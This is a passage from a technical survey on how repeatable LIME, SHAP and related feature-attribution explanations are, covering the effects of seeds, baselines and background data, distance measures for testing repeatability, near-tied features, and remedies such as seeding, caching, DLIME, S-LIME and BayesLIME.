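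With LIME, they compared two settings: the number of superpixels and the seed. Varying the number of superpixels moved the average insertion score 130.5 times as much as varying the seed. This sounds as though the seed hardly matters, but the calculation hides most of its effect. For each seed, Bansal and colleagues averaged the score over all the images before measuring the variation. A seed that happens to help on one image will happen to hurt on another, so averaging cancels most of the noise. If the noise is independent between images and has standard deviation $s$ on each, the average has a standard deviation of

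$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1735}}\approx\frac{s}{42}$$

If changing the number of superpixels shifts every image's score in the same direction, the shifts don't cancel when averaged. If it shifts every score equally, the ratio for one image would be about 130.5 ÷ 42, or roughly 3 to 1. The real ratio could be higher, because the effect of superpixels also differs between images. Either way, the published ratio is based on averages over a dataset, so a person asking about one image will see far more variation from the seed than the published ratio reflects.

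Computational settings can also have large effects when a program stops well short of the limit. Meaningful Perturbation, one of the seven methods, searches step by step for the smallest blur that removes the model's confidence. Varying the number of steps changed its average insertion score 74 times as much as varying its seed did, though averaging inflates this ratio in the same way.

The classifier mattered too. The three scores varied 2.4 times less on average for the robust networks than for the ordinary ones. But few designers would switch models for steadier explanations, since the robust ResNet classified 56% of images correctly, compared with 76% for the ordinary one.

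Bansal and colleagues also found that smoothing can make explanations of different models look more alike. They compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet with plain gradient maps of the robust one. As they increased the number of noisy copies from 0 to 800, the two sets of maps became up to 1.4 times as similar. More copies also make SmoothGrad maps more repeatable, so a designer who looked only at repeatability would choose more, but a user comparing the models could then wrongly conclude that they work alike. The experiment smoothed the maps of only one model, whereas a real system would presumably smooth both, so it doesn't show how much a user would be misled in practice.

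### Two baselines, two correct answers

Question-defining settings cause a different problem, which the shop example illustrates. The shop took £6 by selling three items at £2 each. One possible baseline is the day already described, when the price was £1 and there were no sales. Another is a day when the shop gave one item away, so the price was £0 and the number "sold" was 1. Takings were zero on both days, so the difference to explain is £6 with either baseline.

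| Values the model receives | Baseline (1, 0) | Baseline (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the baseline | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Today's price, baseline number | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Baseline price, today's number | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 × 3 = 0 |
| Both from today | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

Each Shapley value averages a feature's effect when it changes first and when it changes second. With the baseline $(1,0)$,

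$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(6-3)=1.5,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(3-0)+\tfrac12(6-0)=4.5$$

and with the baseline $(0,1)$,

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(6-0)=4,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(6-2)=2$$

The number sold matters three times as much as the price when compared with the day without customers, but the price matters twice as much as the number sold when compared with the giveaway. These values are exact and involve no random sampling, so recalculating them gives the same numbers every time. An explainer can therefore be perfectly consistent and still produce a ranking that depends on a setting somebody chose.

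Checking with a second method wouldn't reveal the problem, because exact integrated gradients gives the same attributions as Shapley values for this model: 1.5 and 4.5 with one baseline, and 4 and 2 with the other.

The output being explained can matter as much as the baseline. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds (a rescaled version of the probability) and its accept-or-reject decision, and found that they could disagree on the signs of attributions and on which feature was most important. The loan example from earlier shows how this happens. With the comfortable customer as the baseline, explaining the score gives income −0.25 and debt −0.15, so income is the bigger reason for the low score. If we instead explain the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, each feature gets −0.5.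 They are equal reasons for the refusal because the lender refuses only when both the income and the debt are the applicant's own.

Evidence on how much the baseline matters for real models is mixed. *FRInGe* (2026) warns that different baselines for integrated gradients can give qualitatively different explanations, but *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that many average scores barely changed across twelve baselines. For one image model, a score ranged only from 0.587 to 0.591 across five single-colour baselines, and from 0.549 to 0.618 across all twelve. However, a user sees only the map, and two baselines that score equally well on average can produce different maps of the same photograph.

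Deletion scores also depend on a baseline, because deleted pixels have to be replaced with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, integrated gradients and occlusion are among the methods with the best possible deletion score when zeros replace the deleted pixels. When random noise replaces them, different methods score best. Choosing an explanation's baseline by its deletion score may therefore only replace one arbitrary choice with another, the choice of replacement pixels in the test.

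### Many Shapley values

Shapley values depend on how researchers define the model's output when features are absent, and they have defined it in many ways. A theorem guarantees unique Shapley values for each definition, but the values can differ greatly between definitions. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) therefore argue that this uniqueness, which people sometimes cite to defend SHAP, means little in practice.

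They also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof for SHAP. The proof's axioms don't rule out a method that adds features in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. In the shop, with the baseline $(1,0)$, always changing the price first gives a credit of 0 to the price and 6 to the number sold. Ruling out such methods requires another axiom, symmetry, which says that features that play equal roles must get equal credit.

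Sundararajan and Najmi also tested the variant mentioned earlier that fills in absent values from similar cases. In their test, these were the data rows that matched the input on the features present. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three of the features, but this variant also gave credit to the other seven. Filling in absent values from a single baseline gave those seven exactly zero credit.

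The matching variant behaves even more oddly when a patient's measurements are all unique in the data. Fixing any one feature then leaves only that patient's row, so the first feature in the ordering is credited with the entire difference and the rest get nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so averaged over all orderings, every feature gets the same credit, whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi tried treating values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations as matches, which added a scale setting. The two tolerances gave different attributions, and they could not say which was right.

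Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline and prove that its Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy a longer list of axioms, including symmetry. Someone still has to supply the baseline. They regard this as "useful flexibility" because whoever chooses the baseline can fit the explanation to the person who needs it. For instance, an applicant refused a loan can't become younger, so the lender can give the baseline the applicant's own age. Age then gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. They acknowledge that choosing a baseline and interpreting the result takes mental effort, which is a drawback in a conversation.

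When no single baseline stands out, they suggest using background data, which requires choosing which cases to include and in what proportions. If the shop's background data contains only days without sales and giveaway days, the number sold ranks above the price when more than 40% of the rows are days without sales, and below it when fewer are.

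## How to test whether repeated queries get the same answer

Using a different baseline changes an explanation even when the explainer uses no randomness. To test repeatability, the tester therefore fixes the baseline and every other setting that defines the question, then reruns the explainer and measures how much the answer changes. The result depends on what the tester lets vary between runs and how they compare the answers.

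### The procedure

1. Fix the trained model, the input and all the settings that the finished system would fix.
2. Choose a distance between explanations that suits what users will see, and write down how much disagreement is acceptable before looking at any results.
3. Run the explainer $R$ times, with a new seed each time. If the system draws new background rows for each query, draw new ones here too.
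4. Compare every pair of runs, which makes $R(R-1)/2$ comparisons.
5. Repeat this for many inputs, and record how many of them got more than one answer.

Suppose a system names the top three features. In five runs, three return {a, b, c} and two return {a, b, d}. Six of the ten pairs match a run of one kind with a run of the other, so six pairs differ. The top-$k$ Jaccard distance measures how much two sets $A$ and $B$ of top features differ:

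$$D_{\text{Jac}}=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The sets {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} share two features out of four, so their distance is 0.5, and the mean over all ten pairs is 6 × 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.3. Both figures are worth reporting because the mean alone can make the inconsistency look small. Six differing pairs in ten suggest that a user who asks twice has about a 60% chance of getting two different lists.

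Dai and colleagues measure inconsistency by comparing only the first run with the later ones. With the Jaccard distance used here, their formula would give 0.25 if the first run returned {a, b, c} and 0.375 if it returned {a, b, d}. Comparing all pairs requires no extra runs, and the result doesn't depend on their order.

Five runs per input can easily miss inconsistent answers. If an explainer returns a second answer 20% of the time, all five runs will agree about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With 20 runs, the chance falls to about 1%. Testing many inputs makes up for using few runs on each when judging the whole system, but not when checking whether one particular explanation is consistent.

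A system with a fixed seed needs two tests. The first repeats a query on the system as deployed, which should return exactly the same explanation every time. The second repeats the query with different seeds to measure how much the explanation depends on the seed. Checking whether the system treats two wordings of a question as the same query requires a separate test with paraphrases.

The result also gives a noise floor for other experiments. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how LIME's explanations change when a numerical feature is split into ranges. The rankings before and after the split had a correlation of at least 0.986 when both explanations used the same seed. Two runs of unchanged LIME with different seeds had a correlation of only 0.944. A comparison without matched seeds would therefore have measured mostly LIME's own noise.

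### Choosing a distance

For systems that show numbers, the usual choices are the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two sets of attributions, and the L2 distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. For systems that show a ranking, rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares two ordered lists and gives more weight to the top. If $A_\ell$ is the share of features that the two lists have in common in their first $\ell$ places, the version that Hwang and colleagues use for $d$ features is

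$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}A_\ell+p^d$$

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) is 1 for identical rankings, so the distance is 1 − RBO. The test has its own setting, $p$, which controls how quickly the weights decrease down the list. Hwang and colleagues use $p=1-1/d$.

These distances can give very different results. For example, we can compare two possible reruns with a run that gives features a, b, c and d attributions of 0.30, 0.20, 0.101 and 0.099.

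| Rerun | L1 | L2 | Top-3 Jaccard | 1 − RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and d exchange values | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| a falls to 0.24, b rises to 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.085 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the first rerun, the numbers barely change, but the user sees a different set of three features. In the second, the leading feature changes, but the top-3 Jaccard distance does not detect this because the set contains the same three features. If a system's explanations take the form "mainly because of a", it needs a test of the leading feature in addition to any other measures.

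Another common test is to correlate two whole rankings. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) tests LIME by averaging Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of runs. Correlating whole rankings works less well when many features hardly matter, because their order is mostly noise. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares overall SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of retrained models. A linear model was the most repeatable on the whole ranking, with a correlation of 0.917 against 0.76 to 0.79 for two kinds of tree ensemble, but the tree ensembles were more repeatable on the top five features.

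*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes two indices for LIME. One of them, the Variables Stability Index (VSI), is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. In the five-run example, four pairs share all three features and six share two, so the VSI is (4 × 1 + 6 × ⅔) ÷ 10 = 0.8, or 80 on its usual scale of 0 to 100.

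The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the size of the coefficients across runs. For each feature, the tester computes a 95% confidence interval for its coefficient in every run that selected it, then calculates the share of interval pairs that overlap. CSI is the average of these shares over the features. Visani and colleagues tried both indices on a model of loan repayment, with ten LIME runs for one borrower and seven features per explanation. The indices revealed a poor choice of kernel width and regression penalty, and took 10 to 12 seconds to compute on a laptop.

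CSI can be high even when the coefficients vary a lot between runs, because noisier runs have wider intervals, which overlap more easily. If two runs estimate the same coefficient with normally distributed errors and the intervals have the correct width, the intervals overlap about 99.4% of the time, however large the errors are. LIME's intervals may not have the correct width, so the index can still fall. A tester should report the raw spread of the coefficients alongside the index. Visani and colleagues add that even an explanation that passes both tests may be far from what the model does.

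### What repeated runs of SHAP show

Hwang and colleagues tested SHAP on four datasets with five types of model, from decision trees to neural networks. They used one seed to control how the model trains and another to control which background rows the explainer draws. Changing only the explainer's seed shows what a user would see on asking again, while changing only the model's seed shows the effect of retraining.

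The explainer was Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values with the weighted regression described earlier. Each explanation used 100 background rows, a common number in SHAP's own tutorials. Each case had five runs, which gave ten pairs to compare. The results below are for FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables, with the model fixed and the background rows drawn at random.

| Dataset | Features | Cases explained | Pairs with a different top three | Pairs with a different leading feature |
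|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 198 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% | 42.9% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious payment problems, the top-ranked feature changed across the five runs for 67.7% of people.

The same explanations looked stable when compared by L2 distance, with the share of pairs above the acceptable limit rounding to 0% for every dataset and model. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability, but part of the contrast comes from how they set the limits. For L2, they calculated how far apart two explanations would be if a fixed total of 0.4 were spread over the features by a partly random process. For ten features, their formula gives a limit of about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from random background rows were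 on average 0.006 to 0.010 away from the one computed with all the training data, so almost no pairs could have exceeded the limit.

For rankings, the limit is the average distance between two randomly disturbed copies of one ranking. On German Credit, this is 0.298 for the top-3 Jaccard distance. Two different sets of three are at least 0.5 apart, so any change exceeds the limit. The 49% is therefore how often the top three changed. That is useful to know, but "above the random reference" makes it sound like a stricter test. A designer would do better to base the limit on what users see, for instance by allowing at most 5% of repeated queries to return a different top three.

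Alice, the refused applicant whose two explanations had no features in common, comes from the German Credit data and is far from typical. Each of her five runs gave a different top three, and no feature appeared in more than three of them. The median applicant in that dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs. The model gave Alice a 94% probability of being a bad risk, so a confident prediction doesn't guarantee a repeatable explanation. For several models on the Give Me Some Credit data, explanations of confident predictions varied more than those of uncertain ones.

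### Where the variation came from

Kernel SHAP's answers can vary because it draws background rows at random and may also sample coalitions, the sets of features it treats as present. Hwang and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 coalitions per explanation. Three of their four datasets have at most ten features, and so at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 coalitions. On those three, the explainer used every coalition and only the background rows could vary. The 42.9% on Give Me Some Credit, one of the three, therefore comes entirely from which 100 people were drawn as background rows.

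German Credit, by contrast, has 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions, so both sources of variation were present. The software's seed for coalitions had no effect in this setting.

Using more rows separates disagreement caused by the choice of rows from disagreement caused by the sampled coalitions. On Diabetes, when every run used all 313 training rows, the disagreement rounded to zero. On German Credit, with all 790 training rows in every run, the two neural networks still had different top threes in roughly 9% to 13% of pairs, presumably because of the sampled coalitions. On Give Me Some Credit, going from 100 rows to 1,600 should cut the sampling error to about a quarter, but 19% of pairs still disagreed, down from 49%.

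With eight or ten features and one fixed set of background rows, Kernel SHAP would look perfectly repeatable. That result would not show whether a system that draws new rows for each query gives repeatable explanations.

### Repeatable but further from the reference

Repeated queries can get similar answers that still differ from the answer the full training data would give. K-Means, one of the methods for reducing sampling noise in the next section, groups the training data into clusters and uses one representative per cluster instead of drawing rows at random. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. They then compared each explanation with a reference that used all the training rows. On Give Me Some Credit with a decision tree, 89% of the K-Means explanations had a different top three from the reference, compared with 6% for random rows.

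Explanations computed with random rows varied around the reference but usually had the same top three. K-Means explanations were nearly the same each time, but between 78% and 90% of them, across the five types of model, had a different top three from the reference. The decision tree figure is the most reliable, because some neural networks gave slightly different outputs in the runs that produced the reference.

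Summarizing the background data can change the answer. Suppose a cluster has ten customers, nine with no missed payments and one with ten. The average is one missed payment, which the software rounds to the nearest value in the data, zero, so the background no longer includes anyone who missed a payment. If any missed payment lowers the model's score by 0.5, an applicant with none should get 0.05 of credit for that when compared with the ten real customers, but gets no credit when compared with the representative.

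The calculation with K-Means is correct, but it uses different background data, which changes the question being answered. A designer who tested only repeatability would still prefer K-Means, and users who think they are being compared with the lender's past customers would get the wrong top three most of the time. A repeatability test should therefore be paired with a comparison against a reference computed with as much data as is practical.

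### When the model changes too

Retraining a model can also change its explanations, even with the same data and a deterministic explainer. On the two small datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, changing the model's seed generally caused more disagreement than changing the explainer's seed. On the two large datasets, changing the explainer's seed caused more.

Retraining a model can change which features it relies on, so conflicting explanations of two retrained models can both be right, unlike conflicting estimates from one fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that such conflicts are unavoidable when features are strongly correlated and interchangeable. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics.

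Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information, so that training with one seed gives a model that relies mainly on income, and training with another gives an equally good model that relies mainly on the ratio. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and second for the other. A ranking that stays the same through retraining must therefore be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features unranked. When features are perfectly interchangeable, their order can flip half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

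One remedy is to average SHAP importances over at least 25 retrained models and report interchangeable features as tied. But an applicant who is refused still needs an explanation based on the specific model used in her case. A tester should therefore record the model version with every explanation and not retrain the model during the repeatability test. Otherwise, a harmless update will look like a fault in the explainer.

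### Why near-tied features swap places

Much of the disagreement over rankings comes from features with nearly equal attributions. The explainer in the earlier loan calculations has a standard deviation of 0.03 in each attribution. If the errors are normal and independent, the chance that one run puts two features in the wrong order depends on the gap between their true values.

| True gap | One run has the wrong order | Two runs disagree |
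|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 48% | 50% |
| 0.03 | 24% | 36% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 21% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 2% |

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, offer a way to tell a real order from a near-tie. Their procedure tests whether the top feature really beats all the others, then whether the second beats all those below it, and stops at the first failure. When the next feature down is the hardest to beat, the test at the 5% level comes down to checking whether

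$$\frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_i^2+\hat\sigma_j^2}}>1.96$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ and $\hat\phi_j$ are the two estimates and the $\hat\sigma$ terms are their standard errors. A single run can supply all four numbers, so a dialogue system could apply the test to every answer without rerunning anything.

With standard errors of 0.03, a gap of 0.10 passes the test and a gap of 0.05 doesn't. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap of 0.002 would take about 1,700 times as many samples as produced those standard errors. When Goldwasser and Hooker explained 30 German Credit cases with SHAP, they couldn't confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of them.

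Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, approach the same problem through repeated runs. They run an explainer 50 times on one input, estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution, and measure how much the distributions $p$ and $q$ of two features overlap:

$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}$$

The score ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which its top $k$ features are all at least 0.9 apart. With normal errors of equal size, a score of 0.9 requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations between the means, so a single run would reverse the order of the two features about 3% of the time.

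In their experiments, SHAP was generally more stable than LIME, but they warn that a wholly unfaithful method can get a perfect score, just as the digit-scrambler would pass any repeatability test. A faithful explainer can also score badly when the model gives two features almost equal weight. In addition, two features with the same average attribution can count as separate if one's attribution varies about twelve times as much as the other's, even though neither ranks above the other.

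### What to do about ties

Testers need to decide how to handle exact ties before they start the test. In another experiment by Hwang and colleagues, on heart-rhythm data with 278 features, every explanation gave ten features a non-zero attribution and left the other 268 tied at zero. Software that ranks the features has to put the tied ones in some order. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that a fixed order, such as alphabetical, makes two rankings look more alike than they are, while breaking ties at random adds noise.

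Some versions of rank-biased overlap (RBO) handle ties directly. One averages over every possible order of the tied items, and suits comparison with a reference ranking, such as the ranking by exact Shapley values. Another also corrects for the information lost to ties, so that a ranking always matches itself perfectly. This corrected version is better for a repeatability test, because none of the repeated runs is a reference.

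When features are nearly tied, the tester should still count every swap a user would see, then work out how many involve features whose order can't be determined from the data. If most do, the problem is largely how the system words its answers. In the five-run example, c and d may be nearly tied for third place. A system that answered "mainly a and b, then c and d about equally" would give the same answer in all five runs, and that answer would be more accurate.

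If the system treats two features as tied whenever their scores are within 0.01 of each other, a pair with a gap of about 0.01 will be tied in some runs and ranked in others. The tester should therefore rerun the test on the final wording as well as on the numbers. It also helps to end the list at a large gap instead of always after three features. For one dataset on customers leaving a company, Conti and colleagues found that LIME's top six features were clearly separate from the rest in about 60% of cases, but its top four in only about 30%.

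## Making sampling-based explanations repeatable

Describing two nearly tied features as about equal removes some of the disagreement between runs, but not the random draws that cause it. The remedies that need the least computation reuse the same draws in every run, while those that need more take so many draws that the particular ones hardly affect the explanation.

### Fixing the seed or storing the answer

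A program can repeat an explanation by resetting its random generator to the same seed before every explanation request. Setting the seed once, when the program starts, isn't enough, because the second request continues the random sequence where the first stopped. Resetting the generator needs no extra model queries, and the only setting it adds is the seed.

One seed may not control every random draw, though. Kernel SHAP's seed for coalitions had no effect in the German Credit test, and Hwang and colleagues hadn't verified that the seed works for Permutation SHAP, a related estimator. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that a single seed may not be enough to reproduce a training run, and advises recording the random state behind each source of randomness, along with the software and hardware. It makes sense to do the same for explainers.

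Storing explanations makes them repeatable even when seeding fails. The system saves each explanation with the model version, the input and every setting, including the background rows, and looks it up when someone repeats the query. The second answer then matches the first even if a software update has changed how the explainer draws samples. It also arrives at once, whereas a seeded explainer has to redo the calculation. However, the lender must keep applicants' data for as long as it wants its answers to match, and storing explanations doesn't make the first answer any faster.

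Neither remedy improves the first answer. In *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023), three runs of Kernel SHAP on one row of a dry bean dataset produced different sets of four relevant features. Over 20 runs with a budget of 200 coalitions, the sets had a Jaccard similarity of 0.74. A system that stores the first run keeps one of these sets and discards the evidence that there were others. The lender should also choose the seed by a rule fixed in advance, such as one seed for everybody, so that no one can try seeds until an explanation suits them.

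### Replacing the random draws

LIME's explanations vary because it invents random copies of the input. Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, use real training data instead, in three steps:

1. Sort the training rows into clusters with hierarchical clustering, which starts with every row in its own cluster and keeps merging the two most similar clusters.
2. Find the training row nearest to the input and take the cluster it belongs to.
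3. Fit a linear model to the black box's predictions for the rows in that cluster.

No step in DLIME is random, so repeated runs give the same explanation. Zafar and Khan compared ten runs of each method on three medical datasets, with two models per dataset and one test case for each. LIME's average Jaccard distance between runs ranged from 9% to 58%, while DLIME's was always 0, as its design guarantees. They didn't test in these experiments whether DLIME's explanations match the models.

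Zafar and Khan used two clusters for every dataset when they tested DLIME, so an explanation meant to be local could rest on about half the training data. One dataset had only 80 usable patients, 64 of them for training, so two equal clusters would leave 32 patients from which to estimate up to about 20 coefficients. Zafar and Khan accept that small datasets may make DLIME less accurate. Two almost identical patients can also fall into different clusters and get explanations from entirely different rows, so DLIME, though consistent, is not necessarily stable.

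DLIME takes little compute to run, because a system can compute the model's predictions for the training rows in advance. But it needs access to those rows, which a company may not have if it bought the model from someone else. It also adds two settings, the number of clusters and the number of neighbours used to choose the input's cluster.

Another approach is to calculate which copies would be most informative. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) point out that many of LIME's random copies lie so far from the input that they get almost no weight, which wastes model queries. They use a technique from the design of experiments to pick the points expected to give the most precise coefficients. With one feature, the best design has two points, one on each side of the input, far enough apart to show the slope clearly but close enough to the input to keep a useful weight.

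Green LIME isn't fully repeatable, because it fills out the sample with small random shifts around the chosen points. It uses shifts because querying a model twice at the same point would add nothing, and they help to average over a jagged model. In a one-feature example with ten queries per explanation, Green LIME had a lower average error than LIME at 10 of 11 inputs, by between almost nothing and 21%. At the remaining input, on the edge of the data, its error was 35% higher. The method adds a setting, the size of the shifts, and assumes that someone has already chosen a good kernel width. In the example, Stadler and colleagues chose the widths by running LIME repeatedly, which used queries the design was supposed to save.

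Kernel SHAP uses every coalition of certain sizes, then fills the rest of its budget with randomly chosen coalitions. With 16 features and a budget of 200, it can use all 32 coalitions that keep either one feature or all but one. The 240 coalitions that keep two or all but two exceed the remaining budget, so it picks the last 168 at random. *Shaping Up SHAP* attributes most of the instability to these random coalitions and proposes choosing coalitions layer by layer.

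The background rows need separate treatment. The simplest remedy is to draw one set and use it for every query, but like a fixed seed, this repeats one arbitrary draw. Choosing the rows more carefully makes the draw less arbitrary. K-Means does this but changes the question the explanation answers, as the results on Give Me Some Credit showed. Compress Then Explain instead selects a small set of rows that aims to preserve the statistical properties of the full data. In Hwang and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, it cut the share of pairs with different leading features from 43% to 32%, which is still far too high for a conversation.

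### How many samples a settled order needs

The remaining remedies reduce the noise by doing more work. Suppose the true attributions of two features differ by 0.02, and the explainer estimates this gap by averaging over its samples. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 from one sample to the next, the average over $n$ samples has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$. To get the order right in 97.5% of runs, the gap must be 1.96 standard errors wide:

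$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5}{0.02}\right)^2\approx2{,}400$$

Even then, two runs would order the features differently about 5% of the time. If the gap between two features is half as large, the explainer needs four times as many samples. If they tie exactly, noise decides which comes first, however many samples the explainer takes.

The time each sample takes depends on the model. In an example from *BayLIME*, a 20-second limit for explaining one prediction of an image network allowed only about 100 samples, or 0.2 seconds each. A small model for loan applications might take a thousandth of a second per sample.

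| True gap | Samples needed | Time at 0.001 seconds each | Time at 0.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 600 | 0.6 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 0.02 | 2,400 | 2.4 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 0.01 | 9,600 | 10 seconds | 32 minutes |
| 0.002 | 240,000 | 4 minutes | 13 hours |
| 0 | No number is enough | – | – |

With the image network's 100 samples, a run would correctly order two values 0.02 apart only 66% of the time, and two runs would disagree on the order 45% of the time. Knab and colleagues list LIME's instability and slowness as separate problems but warn against treating them independently, since making LIME faster can make it less stable.

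Because practitioners want answers in real time, a designer can use the time available to work out which gaps the explainer can resolve. Two seconds allows 2,000 queries to the small model, enough to resolve gaps of about 0.022, but only ten queries to the image network, enough to resolve gaps of about 0.31. The system should report smaller gaps as ties.

A lender can also start the explainer as soon as the model refuses an application, before anyone asks why, so an eight-minute run may be acceptable. This doesn't help when the applicant asks what would have happened with £2,000 less debt, because the explainer can't start on that version of the application until someone specifies it.

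### Sampling until the order settles

A designer doesn't know the gap in advance, so any fixed number of samples will be too large for some queries and too small for others. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) instead determines the number for each query. The name is short for Stabilized-LIME. Gaudel and colleagues use the name S-LIME for a different method, which changes how far from the input the copies lie.

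LIME often chooses its features one at a time. At each step it adds the feature that correlates most strongly with whatever the features already chosen leave unexplained. When two candidates are close, the random copies decide between them, and the choice affects every later step. Stabilized-LIME adds a test:

1. Draw $n$ copies of the input, starting with an initial number $n_0$, and query the model on each.
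2. Find the two features with the strongest correlations, $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$.
3. Add the first feature if its lead passes the test below, then repeat step 2 for the next place.
4. If the lead fails the test, calculate a larger $n$ and start again.
5. If the new $n$ would exceed a maximum, $n_{\max}$, use $n_{\max}$ copies and finish without testing.

The test is

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

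where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference from one copy to the next, and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.96 if a repeat run should agree with 97.5% probability. The factor of 2 is there because both the current run and the imagined repeat contain noise. It doubles the earlier figure, so a measured gap of 0.02 needs about 4,800 copies.

If the lead amounts to only $Z_{p}$ standard errors, calculated with the same factor of 2, the next sample size is

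$$n'=n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_{p}}\right)^2$$

This estimate can be far off. With a true gap of 0.02 and 1,000 copies, the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.016. An error of that size in the first batch would put the estimate at 1,500 copies if the gap is overstated and at more than 100,000 if it is understated. A conversational system therefore needs a firm maximum number of copies.

Zhou and colleagues ran LIME and Stabilized-LIME 20 times each on one breast cancer case and on two patients assessed by a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The figures are average Jaccard similarities between runs, where 1 means every run chose the same features.

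| Features compared | Cancer case: LIME | Cancer case: Stabilized-LIME | Sepsis 1: LIME | Sepsis 1: Stabilized-LIME | Sepsis 2: LIME | Sepsis 2: Stabilized-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Top three | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| Top five | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

These are large gains, but LIME always used 1,000 copies, whereas Stabilized-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the cancer case and 100,000 for the sepsis patients. The comparison doesn't show how well LIME would have done with the same number. The test's real advantage is that it stops early when the order is clear. The score on the cancer case was imperfect because two features had almost equal influence, so either could rank fifth.

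The method adds three settings ($n_0$, $\alpha$ and $n_{\max}$), and the designer must still choose the kernel width. Zhou and colleagues also doubt that a linear model with a few features can describe the sepsis model, a neural network with 600 inputs per patient. If it can't, making the explanation more repeatable won't make it more faithful to the sepsis model.

### Reporting how uncertain the answer is

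BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, introduced in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020), keep the estimates of LIME and Kernel SHAP and add a credible interval to each, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability. Both methods treat the model's output for each perturbed copy of the input as a linear prediction plus an error, and allow larger errors for copies further from the input. The width of the intervals depends on the size of the errors and the number of copies.

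From a small first batch of $S$ copies, the method also predicts how many more it needs:

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

Here $s^2$ is the average weighted squared error of the linear fit, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight of a copy, and $W$ is the largest acceptable half-width of a 95% interval. The 4 comes from keeping each feature in half of the copies. If $S=200$, $s^2=0.01$ and $\bar\pi=0.5$, an interval of ±0.02 needs about 570 more copies, and one of ±0.01 needs about 2,870 more.

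The system can make this prediction before doing the work, so it could tell a user that a more precise answer will take another minute. Slack and colleagues found that the number of samples needed for images of the handwritten digit 4 ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision they tried, and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones. The observed widths were close to those they had requested.

The intervals were also fairly accurate. Slack and colleagues ran each explainer with 100 copies and checked how often its 95% intervals contained the estimate from 10,000 copies. Across 13 sets of test cases, BayesLIME's intervals contained it between 91% and 97% of the time, and BayesSHAP's between 88% and 98%.

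Near-ties cause less trouble here than in Stabilized-LIME, because the explainer stops when the intervals are narrow enough, whether or not they overlap. If two features get −0.10 ± 0.01 and −0.11 ± 0.01, the system can report that their order of importance is uncertain.

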